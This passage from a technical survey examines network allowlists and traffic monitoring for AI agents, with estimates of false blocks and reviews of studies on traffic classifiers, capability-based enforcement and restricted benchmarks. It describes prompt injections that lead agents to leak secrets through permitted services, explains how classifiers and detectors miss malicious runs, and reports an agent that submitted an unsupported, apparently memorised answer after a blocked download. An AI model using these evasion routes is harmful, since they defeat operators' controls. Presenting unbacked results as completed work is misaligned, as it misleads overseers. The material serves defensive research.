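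The estimate is fairly accurate if its assumptions hold. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimate's worst-case mean squared error is about 0.6/*n*, so with 1,000 observations the typical error is at most about 2.5 percentage points. But an agent's connections are not independent, since one search can lead to a dozen related sites. Ben-Hamou and colleagues mention the same difficulty with words in a sentence, which depend on the words before them. The distribution may also change. If the user starts a new project next week, last month's log will be little help in predicting how many new sites the agent will need.

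### A device and an agent compared

The numbers in the next two examples are assumptions, chosen to illustrate the calculation.

Suppose a device contacts its update server with probability 1/60 on any given day. The chance that the server is still missing from the log after 30 days is (59/60)³⁰, or about 60%. After 180 days, roughly the length of the recordings used to build MUDgee's profiles, it is about 5%. If the list blocks the server, the operator can solve the problem by adding it once.

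Suppose that every task an agent performs needs seven destinations. Five are common to all tasks, and the agent picks the other two at random from 1,000 equally likely sites. Each task has a 0.998 chance of not using a given site, so the chance that the site is still unused after 500 tasks is 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 37%. A list learned from those 500 tasks would hold the five common destinations and about 632 of the sites. The probability that both of a new task's sites are on the list is about 0.63², or 40%. In the other 60% of tasks, the list wrongly blocks at least one site.

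| Tasks observed | Sites still unseen | New tasks with a false block | Destinations on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 97% | 186 |
| 500 | 37% | 60% | 637 |
| 1,000 | 14% | 25% | 870 |
| 2,000 | 2% | 4% | 987 |

The Good–Turing estimate is correct here, but it is easy to misread because it measures the share of connections the list would block, not the share of tasks interrupted. Counting each destination once per task, the log of 500 tasks has 3,500 connections, and about 368 sites appear exactly once, so the estimate is 10.5%. Each task makes seven connections, so the share of tasks interrupted can be much higher. An operator can estimate that share by, for example, building the list from older tasks and counting how many of the most recent ones it would interrupt.

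### Fewer false blocks, more excess access

Observing more tasks reduces false blocks in this example. After 2,000 tasks, only 4% of new tasks run into one, but the list then permits 987 destinations for a task that needs seven. An attacker who takes over the agent through an injected instruction can use any of them.

Removing old entries limits the list's size but doesn't prevent false blocks. If the operator keeps only the destinations that appeared in the last 500 tasks, the list will stay at about 637 entries however long the agent runs, but about 60% of tasks will still have at least one legitimate call blocked.

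Wildcards also reduce false blocks by permitting more sites, and they do so faster. Suppose the 1,000 sites are spread evenly over 100 hosting providers, and the operator permits a whole provider once the agent has used one of its sites. After 500 tasks the list will almost certainly include all 100 providers, so there will be almost no false blocks. The list will also be much shorter. But it will permit every other site these providers host, including any that an attacker sets up there later.

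Some excess entries are more dangerous than others. An attacker can do little with a documentation site that only its owner can edit, but much more with a file-sharing service. The number of entries is therefore only a rough measure of risk. Still, somebody has to work out which entries are dangerous, and that is much harder for 987 sites than for seven.

### When most destinations are rare

In one respect, the example makes the learned list look better than it would in practice, because the agent eventually visits all 1,000 sites. Demand on the real web is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few sites are very popular and a very large number are each needed rarely.

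Ben-Hamou and colleagues analyse a family of these distributions with a parameter *α* between 0 and 1, where a higher value means a heavier tail. Leaving aside slowly changing factors, the number of different destinations grows in proportion to *n*^*α*, and the missing mass shrinks in proportion to *n*^(*α*−1). If *α* is 0.5, halving the missing mass takes four times as many observations and doubles the length of the list. If *α* is 0.8, halving it takes 32 times as many observations and makes the list 16 times as long.

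The share of destinations that appear exactly once gives an estimate of *α*. For the domains that Allaham and Diakopoulos collected, the estimate would be about 0.59. Roughly 4,500 domains appeared once among at least 27,000 citations, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is at most about 17%. If the pattern continued, asking ten times as many questions would reduce the missing mass to between 6% and 7% and lengthen the list to about 30,000 domains.

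This calculation is rough because it covers only three subjects and treats the citations as independent, although each question went to all four engines. An engine may also open pages that it doesn't cite. Even so, the calculation suggests that an operator of a general research agent could keep logs for years and still see regular false blocks. An answer has about nine citations, so even a missing mass of 6% could affect a large share of answers.

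One advantage of a heavy tail is that the agent soon visits the most popular sites, so a short learned list can cover a useful part of the traffic. The operator can handle the rest another way, such as by asking the user.

### Agents for which a learned list is enough

The problem disappears if the agent can reach only a small, fixed set of destinations. Suppose a customer-service agent has 20 tools, each tool contacts one server, and each task has a one-in-ten chance of needing any given tool. After 100 tasks, the chance that a particular server is still missing from the log is about 1 in 40,000. The operator may not need a log at all, because the tools' configuration already lists the servers.

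Pykälä and Kaski found a similar difference within a single research question. Their agent's reports overlapped most in the names of countries and known hacking groups, which come from small, familiar sets. The reports overlapped much less in security products and techniques, and each new report added more of these.

An agent is no longer narrow once it has a tool that accepts any web address. A list of its tools would still look complete, because "fetch" was on it from the first day, but it would no longer show where the agent can connect. Even when a list has stopped blocking legitimate calls, it can still allow more access than a task needs. The customer-service agent may need only two of its 20 servers for a particular request, but the list permits all of them.

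### Checking the exact address

An access check can rely on a record of the public web instead of past tasks. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes such a check for ChatGPT and its agents, meant to stop an agent from leaking private data in the URLs it opens.

OpenAI considered permitting only well-known sites, but found that a trusted site can redirect the agent to an attacker's server, and that a strict list produces so many false alarms that users learn to click through the warnings. OpenAI instead checks each address against an index of public web addresses, compiled by a crawler with no access to users' conversations. If the exact address is in the index, it probably contains no secret from the current conversation, and the agent may open it automatically. Otherwise the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning and decides whether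 to open the address.

This suits Tuesday's research well, because the maintainer's blog may be in the index even if no agent has ever visited it. A very new page may not be, so the check will still wrongly block some pages. As OpenAI acknowledges, it guards against leaks through the address itself but doesn't guarantee that a page is free of harmful instructions. It also wouldn't be enough to decide whether an agent may upload a file or send a message, since the private data would then be in the content of the request.

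### Changing permissions, enforced from outside

Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* that permissions should change with the task while enforcement stays outside the agent. They write that traditional security systems assume that designers can predict behaviour and that departures from it may be violations. But an agent departs from expected behaviour in the course of normal work. Static permissions also ignore context, so an agent with legitimate access to a medical record could pass it to a restaurant-booking service.

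Like Pirch and colleagues, Tran and colleagues want enforcement outside the agent. They apply the end-to-end argument from network design, under which a function belongs at the endpoints if only the endpoints can perform it completely. Here the endpoint is the agent, and a manipulated agent can't reliably block its own leaks. They conclude that enforcement belongs in the network, even though the old static rules are not enough.

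Their proposal starts with *capabilities*, which are permissions that the agent has to obtain before it can contact a destination or send data. By default it has none. Each task brings a narrow set that the system can revoke, and each capability specifies a destination, the type of data the agent may send there, and the purpose. A trusted authority issues the capabilities in a form that the agent can't forge. For Monday's bug fix, one of them might allow the agent to send source code to the project's repository in order to submit a patch. (Several research groups have built systems that write permissions for each task.)

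A *central control plane* holds the organisation's policies and distributes them, but does not decide on individual requests. That is the job of a *sidecar*, a separate component that runs alongside each agent and intercepts its external actions. These include tool calls, file access and memory operations as well as network connections, so the proposal covers much more than a firewall does. The sidecar handles a request in four steps:

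1. It intercepts the request before anything happens.
2. It classifies the request by the type of action, the sensitivity of the data and the risk.
3. It sends clear cases to an engine with fixed rules, and cases that depend on context to a second engine, which considers the user's intent, the current task and the agent's recent actions.
4. It allows, changes or refuses the request, or asks a person to approve it, and records the decision.

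The control plane sits in a trusted zone that the agent can't reach, so a compromised agent could not rewrite its own policy. The agent should also have less excess access, because permissions for one task would not be added to a list that applies to every task.

It is less clear that false blocks would become less frequent. A capability must specify a destination, and nobody could have listed the twelve sites for Tuesday's research when the task began. A person or program would have to issue new capabilities during the run, probably based on the context engine's assessment. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that fixed enforcement works best when the workflow is known in advance, and they leave new tools and previously unseen interactions to future research.

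An attacker who manipulates the context that the agent supplies may get the context engine to approve a harmful request. The control plane distributes a list of approved models for evaluating context, so a language model would apparently still make some of the decisions. But that model would be separate from the agent it supervises, so a single injected instruction would be less likely to defeat both.

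Tran and colleagues present the architecture as a reference design and report no experiments on it. They give no figures for how often the sidecar would refuse legitimate requests or for how often an attacker could get a harmful one approved.

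## Measurements of agent traffic

The pages an AI search engine cites are only part of what an agent contacts. Several research groups have now made more complete records by capturing agents' network traffic. Most wanted to know whether an observer can recognise an agent, or tell what it is doing, from encrypted traffic. An operator writing an allowlist instead needs to predict where the agent will connect next.

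For a simple device, the same traffic profile can identify the device and serve as its allowlist. The blood-pressure monitor, for example, is identifiable by its four flows and needs no others. A profile that identifies an agent may not work as its allowlist. Suppose an agent uses the same five servers for every task, plus two chosen from 1,000 sites. The five servers would make it easy to recognise, but an allowlist learned from 500 of its tasks would still interrupt most new ones.

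### Recording agents at work

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded 3,114 runs of coding agents on 20 kinds of task. They used Claude Code with three models, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and Qwen Code. Each run had its own virtual network, so its traffic didn't mix with other runs' traffic. They captured every packet in both directions and kept the agent's log, which gives the time of each model call and tool call. They could then compare the times to work out which traffic belonged to which step.

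The recordings contain 276,417 flows, where a flow is the two-way exchange of packets over one connection. The tasks fall into five scenarios:

| Scenario | Runs | Flows | Flows per run | Most frequent kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working on code and data | 516 | 20,471 | 40 | writing code (16%) |
| Answering general questions | 1,014 | 88,814 | 88 | searching (33%) |
| Assessing scientific evidence | 853 | 42,975 | 50 | searching (43%) |
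| Operating applications | 315 | 69,062 | 219 | writing code (12%) |
| Cybersecurity misuse | 416 | 55,095 | 132 | retrieving source code (9%) |

General questions produced about twice as many flows per run as coding did, which fits the contrast between Monday's bug fix and Tuesday's research. But flow counts don't measure how many servers an agent contacted, since fifty flows could all go to the same one. The high figure for operating applications is an especially poor guide to outbound access, because harmless tasks that change data used simulated services on the local machine.

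### Recognising the task

Li and colleagues then tested 13 existing traffic classifiers. Five came from research on sorting encrypted connections by type, and eight from research on website fingerprinting, the attempt to identify which site someone is visiting through an encrypted network. The classifiers could use features such as the size, direction and timing of packets. The researchers masked the IP addresses so that no classifier could succeed just by memorising them.

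The most accurate classifier, NetMamba, identified the right scenario in 72.7% of the 209 test runs, and the least accurate in 43.1%. For comparison, 72 of the runs were general questions, so always guessing that category would have scored 34.4%. The main difficulty was telling general questions from scientific ones. Across all 13 classifiers, 35.1% of the scientific runs were mislabeled as general questions, and 22.8% of the general ones as scientific. In both scenarios, the agent searches, reads and writes an answer, and slightly under 60% of the traffic is with the model provider.

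An operator who can see the destination addresses would probably identify tasks more accurately, since a connection to a package registry suggests coding. But average accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points when Li and colleagues retrained the eight website classifiers on the model calls alone, and fell by 4.3 points when they used everything except the model calls. Every task calls the model provider, so a classifier can recognise the task quite well without information about the destinations that vary.

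A traffic classifier would be an unreliable way to choose between lists, such as a narrow one for coding and a wide one for research. With five lists, one per scenario, even NetMamba would have chosen the wrong one in 27% of runs. It would also have chosen too late, because it works from a recording of the run, while a filter has to decide about the first connection. An operator who can read the user's request doesn't need to guess the task from packet sizes.

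Single steps were harder to recognise than whole runs. Li and colleagues used a language model to label each step in the logs, then grouped the labels into 47 kinds, such as searching, fetching a page or installing a dependency. The eight website classifiers correctly identified 35.5% to 46.2% of the 2,101 test steps, compared with about 25% for always answering "search". The ten most common kinds made up 72% of the steps but at least 91% of each classifier's correct answers, so the classifiers mostly failed to recognise the rare kinds.

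The labels may partly explain this, since several of the 47 kinds overlap, such as "API query", "API probing" and "API inspection". Repeated groupings from different random starting points agreed only moderately, at about 0.51 on a scale where 1 means identical groups.

### High accuracy and missed attacks

Li and colleagues also tested whether the classifiers could detect runs in which the agent had a malicious task, which was either writing attack code, escaping from a restricted Python environment, or attacking a deliberately vulnerable web shop. All 13 classifiers had an accuracy above 90%, but seven caught fewer than half of the malicious runs.

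Both results are possible because the test set contained 189 harmless runs and only 20 malicious ones. A program that called every run harmless would be right 189 times out of 209. The counts below follow from the published rates:

| Classifier | Malicious runs caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 189 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "harmless" | 0 | 0 | 90.4% |
| AWF | 3 | 3 | 90.4% |
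| FlowLens | 4 | 0 | 92.3% |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 17 | 2 | 97.6% |

AWF caught three attacks but also raised three false alarms, so it was no more accurate than a classifier that never raises an alarm. Deep Fingerprinting was much better, but its two false alarms would still matter on a real network. If one run in 1,000 were malicious, the same rates would produce about 11 false alarms for each malicious run. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two false alarms.

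Four classifiers caught nearly all the attacks on the web shop and none of the other malicious runs. Scanning a website and trying injection attacks produce unusual traffic, while the traffic from writing malicious code looks much like the traffic from writing any other code. A list of allowed destinations has a similar weakness. It can stop an agent from attacking an unlisted site, but writing malicious code may require only the destinations that ordinary coding does.

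In all these runs, the malicious request was the agent's assigned task. None of them tested an agent that had followed a prompt injection while doing honest work, so the scores don't show how well a classifier would detect that kind of exfiltration. (Other researchers have looked for anomalies in tool calls instead of packets.)

### Recognising the agent

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, a system that uses the encrypted traffic between a user and an online agent to identify the agent and the kind of activity. It counts packets and bytes over short intervals and feeds the counts to a neural network. An F1 score combines the share of a classifier's identifications that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. AgentPrint scored 0.866 for distinguishing 50 agents and 0.924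 for distinguishing five kinds of activity.

These scores partly reflect the choice of prompts. Zhang and colleagues wrote prompts that made each agent use its main function, because an email-writing agent asked a casual health question may answer like an ordinary chatbot and do little that is distinctive. Real users will sometimes ask questions outside an agent's main function.

Zhang and colleagues are mainly concerned about privacy, since the agents a person uses can reveal their occupation. Their method, AgentPrint, included the right occupational category in its top three guesses, from 12 categories, for 73.9% of simulated users with high exposure to language models and 69.1% of participants in a study with 49 real people. However, AgentPrint records traffic between the user and the agent, while access control requires measurements of the calls that the agent makes to other sites.

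Websites can also recognise which agent is visiting them. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, sent six agents to the same seven pages 30 times each, with the same instructions. They recorded request timing, details of the TLS and HTTP connections, and mouse and keyboard activity. Using all these features, their classifier distinguished the six agents from each other and from human visitors without error. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT looked almost identical at the network level, and only their behaviour on the page separated them reliably.

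A classifier using only timing reached 85.7% accuracy in a test that also included three conventional web crawlers, but it needed data from the whole visit. With only the first 30 requests or fewer, its F1 score was around 0.3. Seven of ChatGPT's 30 runs took about 700 seconds, much longer than the others, even though the instructions were identical. Kang and colleagues kept the task and website constant, and they warn that timing may also shift if either changes.

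In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested what happens when the task changes. They ran seven browsing agents about 1,000 times each on their own website, where the agents booked flights, shopped or posted in a forum. Some agents pasted text into a form while others typed it, and some jumped straight to a button while others scrolled in stages. A classifier trained on such behaviour in all three tasks had an F1 score of 0.999.

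The researchers then trained the classifier on two of the tasks and tested it on the third:

| Task left out of training | F1, behaviour only | F1, behaviour and browser features |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 0.800 | 0.932 |
| Shopping | 0.743 | 0.971 |
| Flight booking | 0.630 | 0.968 |

For flight booking, the score based on behaviour fell by 0.369. Browser features, such as screen size and installed fonts, prevented most of the loss because they don't depend on the task. However, Wang and colleagues found that the features of most agents running locally largely reflected the test machines, so the scores might be lower on computers that the classifier had never seen.

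The scores in *ANT* may also overstate how well its classifiers would do on new kinds of task. Li and colleagues split their runs at random within each kind of task, so the classifiers had already seen examples of every kind they were tested on.

In an allowlist, the entries for the model provider and the update server don't depend on the task, much like the browser features. The sites needed for a research task vary, more like the behaviour that changed when the agents went from shopping to booking flights. Neither website study could directly measure how destinations vary with the task, because the researchers chose the destination themselves.

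### The same behaviour with a different destination

Sometimes only the destination of its traffic distinguishes an agent from an ordinary program. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) wanted to find agents that employees run on company laptops without approval. They divide what an observer can see of a program into behaviour and identity. Behaviour includes the processes the program starts and the number and timing of its connections. Identity includes the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs are *behavioural twins* if they have the same behaviour but different identities.

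A detector that uses only behaviour must classify two clients the same way if they behave identically. If one is an agent and the other isn't, the detector either misses the agent or raises a false alarm.

Canale and Soulis paired artificial agents with harmless twins for a test on one Windows laptop. In one pair, both Python scripts contact a server every five seconds and send commands to a shell, but the agent contacts Anthropic's model service and its twin contacts the Python package index. The test included 12 agents and nine harmless programs, three of which were twins. One simple behavioural rule flagged any script interpreter that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. It caught nine of the agents, but also flagged all three twins and an ordinary `npm install`.

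Canale and Soulis's detector checks the destination of a program's traffic against a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services and combines this with other evidence, such as configuration files and whether the program has started a shell. It found all 12 agents in most of the five repetitions and flagged none of the harmless programs. This result is weaker evidence of the detector's accuracy because they had corrected two of its rules after seeing how earlier versions did on the same test.

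The twins behave alike because the researchers built them that way. The artificial agents used invalid keys and never received a model's reply. Real agents wait for the reply, which often arrives in small pieces, and then act on it. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a detector could use this timing, but did not test one that does. Li and colleagues' results suggest that such a detector could work reasonably well, since model calls carried much of the information in their recordings.

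It is worth checking where an agent connects as well as how it behaves, because an upload to an attacker's server can involve the same steps, timing and number of bytes as an upload to the user's own server. Behavioural analysis alone can't distinguish the two, but a list of allowed destinations can, provided the attacker's server isn't on it.

The name of a service can also be hard to establish. When a model provider shares addresses with unrelated sites, the detector has to find the name in the laptop's record of recent DNS answers, where it remains for only one to five minutes. The detector also missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted relay. Changing one setting switches many agents to such a relay, so even the model provider's address is fixed only if the operator controls that setting.

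### Searches that leave no destination in the log

A log of destinations can be incomplete even if it covers every connection the agent's machine makes. Claude Code has separate tools for searching the web and fetching a page. In a run that Li and colleagues analyse, it passed searches to the model's provider, so the traffic during a search was mostly with that provider. When the agent fetched a page, its own machine looked up the site's name and downloaded the content, so the destination was visible.

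An agent might answer part of a question from a search alone. The search provider could draw on a dozen sites, but the operator's log would show only the provider. If the agent then opened three of those sites itself, the log would gain three destinations.

This affects a learned list in several ways:

- **The list is too short for later fetches.** The nine sites that the agent saw only through the search are missing from the log. If a later task needs to open one of them directly, the list will block it.
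- **The list can't restrict the search.** Once the provider is on the list, text from any site the provider searches can reach the agent, including text with hidden instructions. The operator can't remove the provider without disabling the agent.
- **The log depends on the choice of tool.** An agent that relies on provider-run searches may seem to need very few destinations. If the operator switches to a tool that fetches pages from the agent's own machine, the same tasks will suddenly need many more.

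Searching was the most frequent kind of step in both of *ANT*'s question-answering scenarios, so the recordings could miss a lot of traffic if those searches ran on a provider's machines. This may help explain why assessing scientific evidence produced only slightly more flows per run than coding, even though 43% of its steps were searches. Some of the searches may not have run on a provider's machines, since the recordings cover several agents and models.

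Wang and colleagues found similar traffic from the website's side when they sent agents to a site with Cloudflare's controls for blocking AI bots turned on. While Claude and Perplexity's Comet were working in a local browser, Cloudflare blocked some requests that came from the two companies' servers. The local agents finished their tasks anyway. The local browser's connections would have passed through a filter on the user's network, but the requests from the companies' servers would not have. ChatGPT Agent and Manus run entirely in the cloud, so none of their browsing would have passed through the filter.

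An operator can restrict a provider-run tool only by disabling it or using the provider's controls, such as the domain filters AWS added to its search service. Having the provider make the connection can also leave an exfiltration route open. If the provider's machines will fetch any address the agent supplies, an injected instruction can make the agent put a secret into an address on the attacker's server. Only a permitted connection to the provider would pass through the operator's own filter.

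### Counting new destinations

None of these results shows how often a new task needs a new destination. Li and colleagues hid the addresses from their classifiers, so the scores can't answer this, whether they are high or low. Their analysis of the logs does show how much runs differ in the kinds of steps they contain. They measured the total variation in bits and divided it into three parts:

| Source of variation | Bits | Share |
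|---|---|---|
| Differences between scenarios | 0.77 | 34.9% |
| Differences between tasks within a scenario | 0.50 | 22.8% |
| Differences between runs of the same task | 0.93 | 42.3% |

The largest share of the variation remains even when the scenario and the task are known. A "task" here is a broad category, such as fixing bugs or answering questions that combine several sources, so runs of the same task may involve different bugs or questions. Some of the variation is probably also noise, because an average run has only about 13 labelled steps and there are 47 kinds of step. Even so, an operator who knows what kind of task is coming would be unsure which steps the agent will take, and two runs with the same steps can visit different sites.

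Measuring new destinations directly would be fairly simple. A researcher could build an allowlist from the destinations contacted in some of the runs and count how many of the other runs it would interrupt.

The recordings behind *ANT* could support such a count if the released files still contain host names or addresses. The 3,114 runs cover 659 specific problems, or nearly five runs per problem, so a researcher could compare three cases:

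1. The list comes from other runs of the same problem. New destinations then result mostly from chance and changes in the web, or from differences between agents if the comparison mixes them.
2. The list comes from other problems of the same kind. This is the situation of an operator whose agent fixes one bug after another.
3. The list comes from other kinds of task. This is what happens when an agent that has only fixed bugs has to do research.

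The researcher would also need to report the length of each list as a rough measure of excess access. Results for agents that use provider-run searches should be reported separately. Otherwise, the count would mix agents that need few sites with agents whose provider visits the sites for them.

Such a count would probably be too low for a general-purpose agent. Li and colleagues took their tasks from public benchmarks, and many of the biomedical questions, for example, may send the agent to the same few literature databases. Their office tasks used a simulated calendar, contact list and email service, whereas a real assistant would need to reach whatever services its user has.

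## Experiments with fixed lists of domains and tools

Traffic recordings show what agents contact when nothing stops them. Researchers have to enforce a list to measure how many tasks still succeed under it, and attack the agent while the list is in force to measure what it prevents. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026. Each list stayed fixed while the agent worked. The lists came from a vendor's defaults, the needs of a task or the agent's role, not from a log of the agent's earlier runs.

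### A list of 205 developer domains

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran 12 models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work such as compiling software, repairing a code repository or setting up a server. Each model worked through a *harness*, the program that runs the agent loop around it. Anthropic's models used Claude Code, OpenAI's used Codex, xAI's Grok used Grok Build, and the rest used Terminus-2. Every model attempted every task three times under each of three policies:

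- No restrictions: the agent has administrator (root) rights, an open network and a writable file system.
- Ordinary user: the agent loses its root rights, but the network and file system stay open.
- All restrictions: the agent must also send its traffic through a proxy with an allowlist, can write only to a few directories, and has no way to regain privileges.

The allowlist had 205 entries, adapted from the default list of Claude Code on the web. It covered code hosts, package registries for most programming languages, container registries, Ubuntu's servers and several large cloud platforms. The proxy also allowed connections to the harness vendor's server. Davidovich and colleagues added no entries for particular tasks, so that the list would not fit the benchmark better than it would fit an operator's work. Each task has a reference solution, and 36 of these need the network. Those 36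 use 30 domains in total, only nine of which were on the list.

Before each attempt, a program tested the sandbox. It tried the forbidden operations directly, then tried to get around the rules, for example by connecting to a numeric address, using an unusual port, or connecting from a child process. It also confirmed that permitted operations still worked, since a broken proxy could block the forbidden ones too. If a required test failed, the researchers discarded the attempt and started again in a new sandbox.

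### How much of the loss came from the network rule

All 12 models solved fewer tasks under the full restrictions, and all of them cost more to run:

| Model | No restrictions | Ordinary user | All restrictions | Change in cost, none to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | +29% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | +167% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | +23% |
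| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | +19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | +35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | +33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | +21% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | +31% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | +47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | +16% |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | +36% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | +34% |

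The average success rate fell from 73.7% to 59.4%. Removing the agents' root rights, with the network still open, accounted for 12.3 of those 14.3 points. The last step added the allowlist, the read-only directories and the stricter privileges all at once, and lowered the rate by only 2.0 points more. Some tasks had become impossible, for example because they require writing to a protected directory. On the 82 tasks that Davidovich and colleagues showed to be solvable under all restrictions, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 66.9% without root rights, and then to 65.1% after the last step.

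The allowlist therefore seems to have lowered scores by about two points at most, but it might have lowered them more without the other restrictions. It broke the reference solutions of 17 solvable tasks, and the other restrictions also broke 11 of these solutions. If an agent already failed such a task as an ordinary user, the proxy could not lower its score further. Chance also affects the scores with three attempts per task, since four models scored slightly higher under all restrictions than as ordinary users.

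The network rule alone made only one task impossible. That task is to find the number of tokens in a dataset, which requires a file that only Hugging Face's servers provide. In every other case, the agent could get an equivalent file from a permitted host. For example, if the proxy blocked CRAN, the usual package archive for the language R, the agent could install the same packages from conda-forge.

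The rate of false blocks therefore depends on whether we count domains or tasks. The list lacked 21 of the 30 domains that the reference solutions use, but it ruled out only one of the 89 tasks. The earlier calculation with 1,000 equally likely sites assumed that no site could replace another. That is too pessimistic for software packages, because several servers usually hold copies. It is more realistic for Tuesday's research, because a maintainer's blog or a forum thread often exists in only one place. More than half of the reference solutions in Terminal-Bench don't use the network at all, so the benchmark provides little evidence about research tasks.

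The substitutes were available partly because the list was so broad. After the proxy had blocked Hugging Face's own domain, one of the researchers' own solutions fetched a Hugging Face model from old storage under `*.amazonaws.com`, a wildcard that AWS itself warns is broad. The reference solutions used only nine of the listed domains, so almost all of the 205 entries, apart from the model providers' servers, allowed access that the tasks didn't need. Davidovich and colleagues measured how much the restrictions hindered the tasks, but did not test whether they would stop an attack.

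### How agents reacted to refusals

Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they found out through error messages. A request to a blocked domain returned an HTTP 403 error with no explanation.

Of the 2,051 fully restricted runs with complete records, 500 had at least one network refusal. These runs averaged 10.5 network refusals, while runs with at least one privilege refusal averaged only 1.4 privilege refusals. By a rough count, 62% of the network refusals came from retrying a destination that the proxy had already blocked, in one case 86 times. Many of these retries may not have been the model's decision, because package installers retry automatically. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model by reinforcement learning, describes a proxy that sends the reason with the 403 response, so tools fail immediately instead of hanging.

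Agents seldom gave up. On the 82 solvable tasks, early stops rose only from 2.4% to 2.7% of runs, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. Successful restricted runs used 26% more tokens than successful unrestricted runs by the same model on the same task.

To find out why, Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times per condition on two tasks and read all 200 restricted runs. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks. The success rate stayed at 84% for building a compiler but fell from 90% to 29% for training an image classifier. Almost all the extra cost came from workarounds, in which the agents abandoned the blocked route and rebuilt their tools from source code or looked for substitute data. An operator who counts only failed tasks would miss much of this cost. Grok 4.5, for example, had the smallest drop in success of the 12 models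 but by far the largest increase in cost.

Some agents also gave an answer without the data they could not fetch. In 13 runs of the token-counting task, the agent submitted the correct number even though it could not have downloaded the file. Davidovich and colleagues examined one of these runs and found that the agent's request was refused and that it never downloaded the file or did any counting. The model may have remembered the number from its training data. The benchmark marked the answer as correct because it checked only the number. In ordinary work, an agent that responds to a refusal this way could give the user an unsupported figure.

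### A list declared for each task

An operator who knows the task in advance can write a much shorter list. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes SplitBench, a system that keeps coding agents from cheating on benchmarks. Each task declares the domains its agent may reach, and a task that needs none gets no proxy. The proxy also compares the server name in the TLS handshake with the permitted name and rejects names that resolve to internal addresses.

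The model provider's servers may also offer web search and file storage, which the proxy can't control. SplitBench therefore sends model requests through a separate *relay*, which by default forwards only requests for the model's next output (inference). The relay adds the account's credentials, so the agent never holds a key that it could use elsewhere. With this default, an agent that needs web search has to get it from somewhere other than the model provider.

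Houlamy and colleagues moved 180 tasks from two coding benchmarks into SplitBench and ran two agents on them twice in each setting. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 121 and 120 tasks in the original setting and 118 and 125 under SplitBench. GPT 6.1 Sol solved 142 both times in the original setting and 140 and 134 under SplitBench. The median working time barely changed. These results suggest that a short list need not hurt performance much when it fits the task, but they don't isolate the effect of the network rule, because SplitBench also changes the grading and discards software that the agent installs outside the task's files.

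The conditions also favoured fixed lists, because whoever prepares a benchmark task can read its reference solution before writing the list. An operator doesn't have a reference solution for a user's next request.

A list that fits the task can still permit too much, because allowing a domain gives the agent access to the whole service. Houlamy and colleagues note that their proxy detects where a connection goes but not what it carries. An agent could use a permitted site to read a published solution to its own task, or attack the site itself.

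*Avalon-M1* describes a case where an agent fixing a bug in a Go project may need other packages from the public Go registry. The registry also serves later versions of the project that already contain the fix, and a domain rule has to permit both the packages and the later versions or neither. The *Avalon-M1* proxy decrypts the traffic and can apply rules to the host, path and HTTP method. It first denies every path that belongs to the project or its copies, then allows the rest of the registry. However, somebody has to work out those paths for each task.

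### Secrets sent to a permitted destination

A short allowlist works well against an attacker whose server is not on it. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested prompt injections in web content telling the agent to send data out. An allowlist of four domains blocked every attempt, while a combination of two other defences let more than half of the attacks succeed. The attacks used a destination outside the list, so the experiment did not test what happens when a permitted service receives the secret.

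Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested that case in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*. Their agent ran on a single local model and did small jobs in a code repository, some of which required sending a report to an approved service. In the attack runs, the attacker placed instructions in material the agent would read, such as a project's introductory file. The instructions were either to send a secret to an unapproved service, to send it to the approved one, or to change a protected file. The secrets were fake, and the researchers checked what arrived at the services instead of relying on the defences' logs.

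They compared five configurations. The *destination check* looked at each proposed call and approved or refused it by its destination, without examining the content. The *network block* ran the agent's tools in a sandbox with no outside connection and with protected files set to read-only. The *mediator* was a program outside the sandbox that sent approved requests on the agent's behalf. There was a first set of 110 runs and a larger set of 300:

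| Configuration | Harmful attack runs, first set | Legitimate tasks done, first set | Harmful attack runs, larger set | Legitimate tasks done, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Destination check | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Network block | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Check, block and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
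| The same, with content matching | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

With the network blocked, the researchers observed no harm in either set, but every legitimate task that needed the network failed. In the larger set, all 12 runs that needed it failed and all 12 local runs succeeded. The share of legitimate work lost by blocking everything is therefore the share that needs a connection. The lack of harm is weaker evidence for the block than it seems, since many of the attacks also failed with no controls.

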